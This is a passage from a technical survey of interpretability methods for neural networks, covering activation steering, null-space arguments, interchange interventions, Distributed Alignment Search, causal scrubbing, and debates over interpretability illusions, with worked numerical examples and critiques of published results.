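The filter doesn't explain all of the improvement. At layer 31, repeating the test without the filter produced three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain the discrepancy between the two unfiltered results. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features were discarded, while the averages for the other methods include every concept.

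*From Input to Output* describes a different filter, which selects features using separate explanations of their input and output. On 500 AxBench pairs in the smaller model, it did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter, measured across different shares of features kept. These figures imply that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter here.

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the labels, because AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of the SAE features. A feature with a wrong description would fail even if it steered well towards something else. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they found the tag that its activations best predicted, and they kept the 50 strongest matches that also passed a minimum output score.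 They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas they say AxBench used one for all.

On several of the sites, the relabelled features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting. But prompting scores also rose with the new concepts, which suggests that these were easier. The LoRA score came from the old concepts, so the comparison may favour the relabelled features. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, which is better evidence for Jørgensen and Hansen's view.

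Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference to their results. This conflicts with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are little help in predicting which features steer well. Accurate labels may explain part of the disagreement, since a feature that reliably tracks baseball across many posts is a better candidate than one whose description came from a few passages. A low steering score can result from a wrong label, a badly chosen strength, or a feature that detects the concept without making the model express it.

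### Whether only one vector would work

Even when steering succeeds, a different vector might have done the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument for this starts from a linear approximation. For small edits, the logits o change by roughly

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of h. Suppose there is a non-zero vector n for which Jn = 0. Such vectors make up the *null space* of J. For any number β,

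J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

so v and v + βn have the same effect on the output, and there are infinitely many such vectors. If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 1/√26, or about 0.20. No test of the output could show which of the two the model "really" uses.

The algebra is correct, but it needs two conditions that may not hold in a real model. The first is that J has a null space, which requires its rank, the number of independent directions that affect the logits, to be smaller than its number of columns. J's shape doesn't guarantee this, because J has one column for each of the few thousand entries of h and one row for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the *effective* rank is much smaller, which means that many directions have little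 effect. Directions with a small but nonzero effect are not in the null space, and a large enough change along them can still alter the output substantially. If the output in the example were the first coordinate plus 0.01 times the second, (1, 5) would produce 1.05 instead of 1, but (1, 500) would produce 6.

The null space must also be shared across prompts, because J changes with the input. If the output depends only on the first coordinate for one prompt and only on the second for another, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) produce the same output on the first prompt but different outputs on the second, because the two null spaces have no direction in common.

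Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the trait in the output. They compared scores with and without the added vector using Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation, and treated the effects as equivalent when d was below 0.2. Over ten random vectors, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors, three of the ten combinations of trait and model averaged above 0.2, with a maximum of 0.291.

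These differences may be small simply because the steering vectors are long. The paper doesn't give their length, but if v has length 20, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 3 degrees. The two edits would then be nearly the same and should have nearly the same effect, with or without a null space.

A separate test avoids this problem by making the perpendicular vector as long as v. A vector in the null space wouldn't move the logits at all, but adding this one moved them 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as the original steering did in Qwen, and 0.54 to 0.84 times as far in Llama.

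Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But the ratio would be about 0.71 (1/√2) even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, whereas replacing v with a random vector, which will be nearly perpendicular to v, moves it by about √2 L. Qwen's ratios were close to that, between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were mostly lower, which suggests that its output is more sensitive to v than to a random direction, though it still responds to both.

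They also estimated the null space's size without using J, by counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still have a large effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between variation and effect.

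The paper also leaves unclear how much the original vectors changed the traits. It shows trait scores without steering only as the starting points of plotted curves, and reports no effect size for steering compared with no steering. If v barely changes the score, many other vectors will look equivalent to it. This could explain the paper's most striking result: two Llama vectors for sentiment pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54), yet their effects differed by only 0.19. Steering did change the logits, but logits can change a great deal without changing the sentiment.

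In another test, adding the perpendicular vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variance in the classifiers. But noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which would normally make the change smaller when measured in standard deviations.

The experiments therefore don't demonstrate a large null space. Work that compares different vectors of equal length provides better support for the more modest conclusion that changing the output doesn't identify a unique vector.

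### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) set out to distinguish an edit that pushes the model towards an answer from one that changes a value the model is computing with. For their first experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They used two sets of rules, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

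Partway through a series of moves, the researchers changed the activation at the token for the hidden bit, using the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values. They left the written token unchanged. Suppose the bit is 0 and the edit sets it to 1. If the next move flips the bit, the model should now write 0, and if the move preserves it, the model should write 1. An edit that merely favoured the answer "1" would produce 1 in both cases.

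The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. Edits of the same rank in other directions did so in about 2%. Two further tests checked that the edit supplied a state instead of an answer:

- *Changing the move.* With the edited state held fixed, the model's answer matched the actual move more often than an alternative move, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.
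- *A conflicting continuation.* The researchers pasted in an activation from a real run in which the same state had led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, and the pasted run's continuation in the rest.

Shih and colleagues call the edited part of the activation a *register*, after the small storage locations that hold a computer's working values. Mistral-7B, trained the same way, reached 93% and 94% agreement. When Qwen wrote its own series of states, a single edit carried through to the final answer in 72% of cases for Q₈ and 85% for D₈.

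The training produced this register. In models that hadn't learned to write the intermediate states, a probe could still read the bit perfectly, because it was the model's current input token, but editing the bit left the next state at chance. The experiment therefore clearly shows what a usable internal state looks like, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models contain many of them.

Editing only the direction with the largest variance wasn't always enough. For D₈, the edit worked only after the researchers added a second direction. The connections that used the value also differed between the two tasks. Blocking one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect for Q₈, while blocking four removed 69% for D₈.

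Shih and colleagues then tried to change the Q₈ state with a *function vector*, a steering vector built from the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80%, so someone looking only at the answers could have mistaken one edit for the other. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay within the register's directions. The vector doesn't write to the register directly, though later layers may convert the edit into a change to the register.

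### Steering at natural scale

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. The theorem rules out only exact matches, and it doesn't show how far a steered activation is from the nearest one that a prompt could produce.

Steering in a straight line can cause problems even between two natural activations. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between opposite points is the centre, which represents no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that following the curve instead gives more natural outputs on questions such as which day is four days after Monday. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), straight-line steering shifted the mean of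 a model's predicted distribution from 300 to 500, but also made the distribution much wider than intended.

Shih and colleagues measured the problem of size directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past, and Llama-3.1-8B examples of translating English into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat). They then edited the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt to see which edits would restore the right answer.

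An edit scores 1 in the table if it increased the right answer's margin over an alternative as much as patching in the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer did. The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
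| Function vector scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Qwen, the function vectors worked only when they were 77 times as long as the typical natural change, and in Llama only when they were 26 times as long. Vectors this long can't be recreating the activation the model normally has at that point when it does the task.

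In Llama, only the function vector for the task being tested helped, but in Qwen the vector for a different task worked at least as well. Successful steering in Qwen is therefore weak evidence of what the direction means. The Qwen result supports the claim that different vectors can produce similar behaviour more directly than the null-space experiments do.

The natural-scale result needs careful interpretation because even the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect at that layer. The information needed for the task may be at other tokens, where the examples were still shuffled, or spread over several layers. If so, a small edit at that one point may have been unable to work, whatever its direction. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model, and they chose both because the usual form of steering worked well there.

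Two further experiments tested what the large vectors were doing. Subtracting a vector a few layers after adding it eliminated the task-specific effect, which should have persisted if the vector had switched on a lasting "do this task" state. The vectors also didn't act as a general signal for "the correct answer". When the researchers swapped which of two labels stood for the correct answer, the unsteered models mostly followed the new mapping, but the effect of steering did not reverse.

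Shih and colleagues therefore treat an edit as changing a computational state only if later operations use the new value in the way the interpretation implies. If later layers use the French neuron as a signal that the text is French, raising its activation should favour "chat" where the next word should mean "cat" and "deux" where it should mean "two". An edit that favoured the same few French words in both places might produce more French, but it wouldn't support this interpretation. The test requires a prediction for each context, and therefore a hypothesis about how the rest of the network uses the value.

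## Interchange interventions: testing a hypothesised algorithm

Some hypotheses about a network are precise enough to write as an algorithm with named intermediate values. Such a hypothesis predicts exactly what the network should output when a researcher changes one of those values. Under *causal abstraction*, the theory behind this kind of test, a network implements an algorithm if changing a value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always give the same output.

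### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The network might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same answer for every input, so testing the network's answers cannot distinguish them.

They do differ in their intermediate sums, which a researcher can swap between two inputs. The *base* is the input being processed, and the *source* is the input that supplies the replacement value. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, and suppose that a group of neurons, L, may hold the intermediate sum. An *interchange intervention* makes the swap in both the algorithm and the network:

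- If the algorithm computes a + b first, the source's intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9. Adding the base's c gives 9 + 3 = 12.
- If it computes b + c first, the source's intermediate sum is 5 + 7 = 12. Adding the base's a gives 1 + 12 = 13.
- In the network, the researcher patches L's activation from (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) and checks the output.

An output of 12 fits the first algorithm and 13 fits the second. If the output stays at 6, L had no effect on this answer. If it becomes 16, the source's total, L probably carries the whole sum.

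The inputs must be chosen so that the two algorithms predict different outputs after the intervention. Geiger and colleagues used (4, 5, 6) as the source, for which both predict 12. For a source (a′, b′, c′), the predictions are a′ + b′ + c and a + b′ + c′, which differ only when a′ − a and c′ − c differ. A source of (4, 5, 7) would separate the two algorithms, but an output of 13 would also fit a third algorithm that computes a + c first.

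Testing more pairs would settle that question, but it would not show that L stores the sum of a and b. L might store them as two separate numbers that the network adds later. Swapping both numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum, so the outputs would match for all million possible pairs.

### Scoring the match

An *alignment map* specifies which part of the network's activations corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. Here it links L to the intermediate sum, V. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

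IIA = share of pairs (base, source) for which N(base; L ← source) = A(base; V ← source)

N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm, and the arrow means that the value on the right comes from the source run. Networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

A high IIA can be weak evidence for the hypothesised algorithm, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions perfectly, and the algorithm's answer changes in only 40% of swaps. Swapping neurons that have no effect on the output would still give an IIA of 0.6.

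### Distributed Alignment Search

A variable may not have its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, construct a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and its answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing p with the source's value should make the answer true. But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

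The network does use p and q, but each is spread over both neurons. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Swapping the p coordinate and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network now outputs "true", as predicted.

*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
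2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, swap the variable in the algorithm and record the resulting output. This is the *counterfactual output* that the network should produce.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation vector by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
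5. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the counterfactual output. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure IIA on new pairs that played no part in training R, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal, written (w = x) = (y = z). For the algorithm that computes both equalities first, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS never exceeded 0.55, which is close to chance. These scores come from the training pairs, which is a weakness, but a rotation matrix of at most 32 × 32 numbers could hardly have memorised 640,000 training pairs.

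They also addressed the problem of L storing a and b separately. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation within that subspace could isolate the identity of a word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so BERT was storing the words and not the relation between them. In the equality network, the same check gave an IIA of about 0.51, which suggests the network represents the equality itself.

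### Four algorithms for one task

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of DAS that also learns the number of dimensions to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They told the model to say yes only if an item's price fell within a stated range. It was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly:

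| Algorithm | Intermediate value | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 |

Suppose the base input has a price of $4 and a range of $2 to $6, and the source input has a price of $7 and a range of $5 to $9. Both prices are in range, so both answers are yes. Under the left-boundary algorithm, the swapped value is whether the price is above the lower limit. This is true for both inputs, so the answer stays yes. Under the mid-point algorithm, the swap changes the middle of the range from $4 to $7. The base price is now $3 from the middle, which is more than $2, half the width of the base's range, so the answer becomes no.

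The results favour the two boundary algorithms. These are compatible, since the left-boundary algorithm leaves the upper limit to the final step. The other two algorithms scored about 0.60 with a random rotation at the location tested, so their scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are weak support for them. All four figures in the table are inflated because each is the highest over many layers and token positions and the best of three training runs. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

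The alignment carried over to new prompts, which is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the left-boundary algorithm on the range $5.49 to $8.49, where its IIA was 0.94. On the range $2.51 to $5.51, the same rotation scored 0.95 without further training. A rotation for both boundaries scored 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score doesn't show that the structure is absent, because the network might encode the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted alignment maps, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm, so a high score is informative only if the map is restricted.

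### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, checks whether the output stays the same under every change that should not affect it. If L holds a + b, replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 9) should leave the answer at 6, since a + b is 3 for both inputs. If L holds b + c instead, the answer will become 1 + 12 = 13.

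Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either is. The third number and component C don't matter. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each component that the hypothesis includes, pick a random input on which it should have the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also above 3.
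3. Repeat this for whatever feeds into that component, with a new random input each time.
4. Replace everything that the hypothesis calls unimportant with activations from any random input.
5. Calculate the output from this mixture, and average the loss (the model's error) over many repetitions.

The score compares this loss with that of the intact model and with the loss when the correct answers are shuffled:

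performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

If these losses are 1.0 shuffled, 0.4 scrubbed and 0.2 intact, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

The researchers tested a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They had identified three attention heads that seemed to carry the relevant information, and had an account of what each depended on. The score was 88% when they added the account of two heads, 84% when they added the account of the third instead, and 72% when they added both accounts. In another small model, a simple explanation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, recovered only 35% of performance. Allowing information to flow along more paths raised this to 86%.

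A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. The test of the full account of the parentheses model, for example, combines activations from up to 51 inputs. A score of 72% for a detailed hypothesis may therefore be better evidence of understanding than 88% for a vaguer one. One of the researchers later wrote that they did not really know what such scores mean.

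Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis because errors cancel in the average. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial computations whose structure they knew. They report that it could recognise true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but that some false ones passed when scrubbing improved performance on some inputs and harmed it on others. Suppose the intact model's losses on two inputs are 0.1 and 0.9, and scrubbing changes both to 0.5. The average is still 0.5, so the score is 100%, although the model now behaves differently on both inputs. Comparing the outputs input by input would reveal the problem.

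Redwood Research lists other ways for a wrong hypothesis to pass. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component represents. Leaving out negative components, such as GPT-2's negative name movers, can inflate the result, as it can with circuit scores. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add true details to a hypothesis to see whether the hypothesis's score changes.

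### Requiring every step to match

IIA and causal scrubbing both test internal steps by their effect on the output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms that also compare the network's internal steps with the interpretation's. The paper divides the network and the interpretation into the same number of steps. An *abstraction* function translates the network's activations into the interpretation's values, much as a probe does, and a *concretisation* function translates those values back into activations.

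| | One step | All steps from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values match | Given the network's translated state before the step, the interpretation predicts its state after it | Given only the input, the interpretation predicts the network's state after each step |
| The output survives replacement | Replacing one step of the network with the interpretation's version preserves the answer | Replacing every step up to that point preserves the answer |

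Each condition must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, so a smaller ε means a closer match. Testing each step separately isn't enough because the errors can add up. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole interpretation may fail on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. They concluded that the first layer reads the conditions and the second tests assignments of true and false to the variables. In the second layer, each of 34 neurons responds to formulas that certain assignments make true, and any one of these neurons can produce the answer "satisfiable".

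The 34 neurons are described in two ways. The simple description is a list of assignments, and a neuron is expected to be active if any of them works. The other description uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Upper estimate of disagreement with the network | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of active neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
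| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Someone comparing only the answers would have chosen the simple lists, even though they are worse at predicting which neurons are active. The internal test is strict, because one wrong neuron makes the whole pattern count as wrong. Palumbo and colleagues improved the output results by setting active neurons to 2, although they counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this higher value, replacing the neurons changed up to 13.5% of answers for the simple lists and 24.9% for the trees.

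The axioms require exact matches, so researchers must decide when two continuous values count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate states with the same effect on later steps as equal. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed on essentially every input. Defining equality by later effects makes the internal test closer to an output test, which the axioms were supposed to improve on.

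### Explanations that help prove a bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it helps them prove about the network. They study one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest number in a list. They turn each explanation into a program that calculates the network's guaranteed minimum accuracy from its weights.

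An explanation can reduce the computation a proof needs. Without one, a computer can still complete the proof by running the network on every input, but lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 require 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs, and each extra number multiplies that by 64. If an attention head always favours larger numbers and copies the one it attends to, the computer can check how strongly the head favours each number over the others instead of checking every list.

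The quality of a proof is therefore measured by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one and how much computation the proof takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) relates these measures to the accuracy and simplicity of the explanation. If a network is right 99% of the time, an explanation that proves at least 95% captures more of what makes the network accurate than one that proves 40% with the same amount of computation. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program has to check the explanation against the weights, but the guarantee will usually be too low to be useful.

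A low guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is false, however. Every explanation leaves out small effects, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of them. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 logits, and the explanation omits ten effects of up to 0.3 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1 or less, which leaves the answer unchanged. But in the worst case they add up to 3, so the proof can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

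## How a false hypothesis can pass an interchange test

An interchange intervention counts in favour of a hypothesis whenever the swap produces the predicted answer, even if it does so by a route the network doesn't normally use. The risk of passing a false hypothesis is greatest when researchers use Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) or a similar method, because gradient descent selects for directions that give the predicted answers, regardless of how they do it.

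### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The patch measures how far apart the two activations are along the vector v, then moves the base activation that far along v. This can change the answer only if the activations differ along v and moving along v affects the output, but v can get these two properties from unrelated directions. Activations along a *disconnected* direction vary with the input but have no effect on later layers. Activations along a *dormant* direction would affect the output if they changed, but they stay constant on the inputs being tested. If v lies halfway between the two directions, a difference along the disconnected one causes the patch to move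 the activation along the dormant one.

Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the input to the output, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

- The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by 4/√2 along v.
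- Moving the base activation that far along v adds (2, 2, 0), giving (3, 2, 1).
- The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input.

This works for every pair of inputs, although v leaves out the only unit that normally carries the input to the output. Patching either the first or the second unit alone would leave the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. The name movers rely on a signal about whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which sits between most of the heads that send the signal and the heads that use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through.

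The researchers patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. A 100% reduction in the correct name's margin would leave the model with no preference between the names.

| Patch | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
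| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output matrix converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, which leaves a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions that are disconnected from everything later in the model. Removing the null-space part of the learned direction eliminated most of the patch's effect. The same check made little difference in the residual stream.

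Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the correct answer, even though it replaced everything the single-direction patch replaced. One explanation is that the single-direction patch activated a dormant pathway. Another is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the single-direction patch changed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues show that these explanations are mathematically equivalent. They find the second implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

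Hase and colleagues found that facts can be edited in layers that don't seem to store them, and dormant pathways may also explain this. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that had no part in recalling the fact.

### The dispute over the term "illusion"

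Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that inputs naturally cause some variation that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable can lie partly in the null space. Ordinary activation patching copies this ignored variation too.

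To show that the null-space check can reject a good direction, they apply it to the third unit of the toy network, (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector produces only 20% of the full change, giving an output of 1.8.

However, the 20% figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to (1, 0, 1), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this calculation it removes the loss.

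The check still fails in this network, but for a different reason. A network with a single output has only one connected direction, so the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden coordinates can make the illusory direction act as the third unit. They argue that GPT-2 is different because the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

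Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. By comparison, their own work on Alpaca reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin because several components often share a signal. Three components that each removed half the margin would together reverse the answer, though none would alone.

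The reply shows that having a disconnected part isn't enough to discredit a direction, and that a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected this direction. Neither point explains why one direction had a large effect when the whole MLP had almost none, or shows that a high IIA rules out a spurious route.

### Maps that do the algorithm's work

DAS normally restricts the alignment map to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that one of these functions will match any network to any algorithm, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, depends on five conditions:

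- *Countable inputs:* it is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- *Injectivity:* in every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- *Surjectivity:* for every layer and every possible answer, there is some activation that would make the network give that answer, with no tie.
- *Enough room:* the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
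- *Correct answers:* the network already solves the task.

They also prove that transformers with random initial weights are almost surely injective, if rounding is ignored. Surjectivity can fail in some language models, but earlier work suggests that most can produce nearly every token.

The proof constructs the map. Injectivity means that an activation identifies its input, and the input determines every value the algorithm would compute. The map can therefore recode each activation so that every coordinate identifies the input by itself. A swap then produces a mixed code, with one coordinate from the source and the others from the base. This code determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. Surjectivity guarantees that some activation makes the network output that answer, so the inverse map can convert the mixed code into such an activation.

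In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, the two algorithms predicted 12 and 13 after the same swap. One map converts the mixed code into an activation that makes the network output 12, and another converts it into an activation that makes the network output 13. Both algorithms match the network perfectly, but the answers the network outputs come from the map.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data. To test whether one could be found, Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again to identify the indirect object, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable was whether the person giving something was named first or second. The answer was always one of the two names, so guessing at random would be right about half the time.

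The non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although these never learned the task. Neither kind of model meets the theorem's last condition, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers. But the maps didn't always succeed. In one of five further versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start, even a complex map failed to find an alignment. The researchers suspect they hadn't trained that map well enough.

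Simpler maps gave more informative results. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA before and after that point, whereas maps with one or two layers reached it only as training advanced. Linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. But even their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also have learned part of the task.

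Sutter and colleagues then trained small networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to calculate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. This is logically the same as "B and (A or C)", so there are two natural algorithms with different intermediate values. In the layer that the researchers had trained to hold these values, linear maps distinguished them:

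| Algorithm the network learned | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| B and (A or C) | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |

With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. This result supports using linear maps, but training had put each variable in its own set of neurons, which is the easiest arrangement for a simple map to capture. The result doesn't show that linear maps would work on a variable that a network encodes non-linearly, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

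Researchers who restrict the map may therefore miss variables that the network uses, while those who lift the restriction can find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear results but acknowledge that they can't give a formal reason for this.

### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before, still writing "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one.

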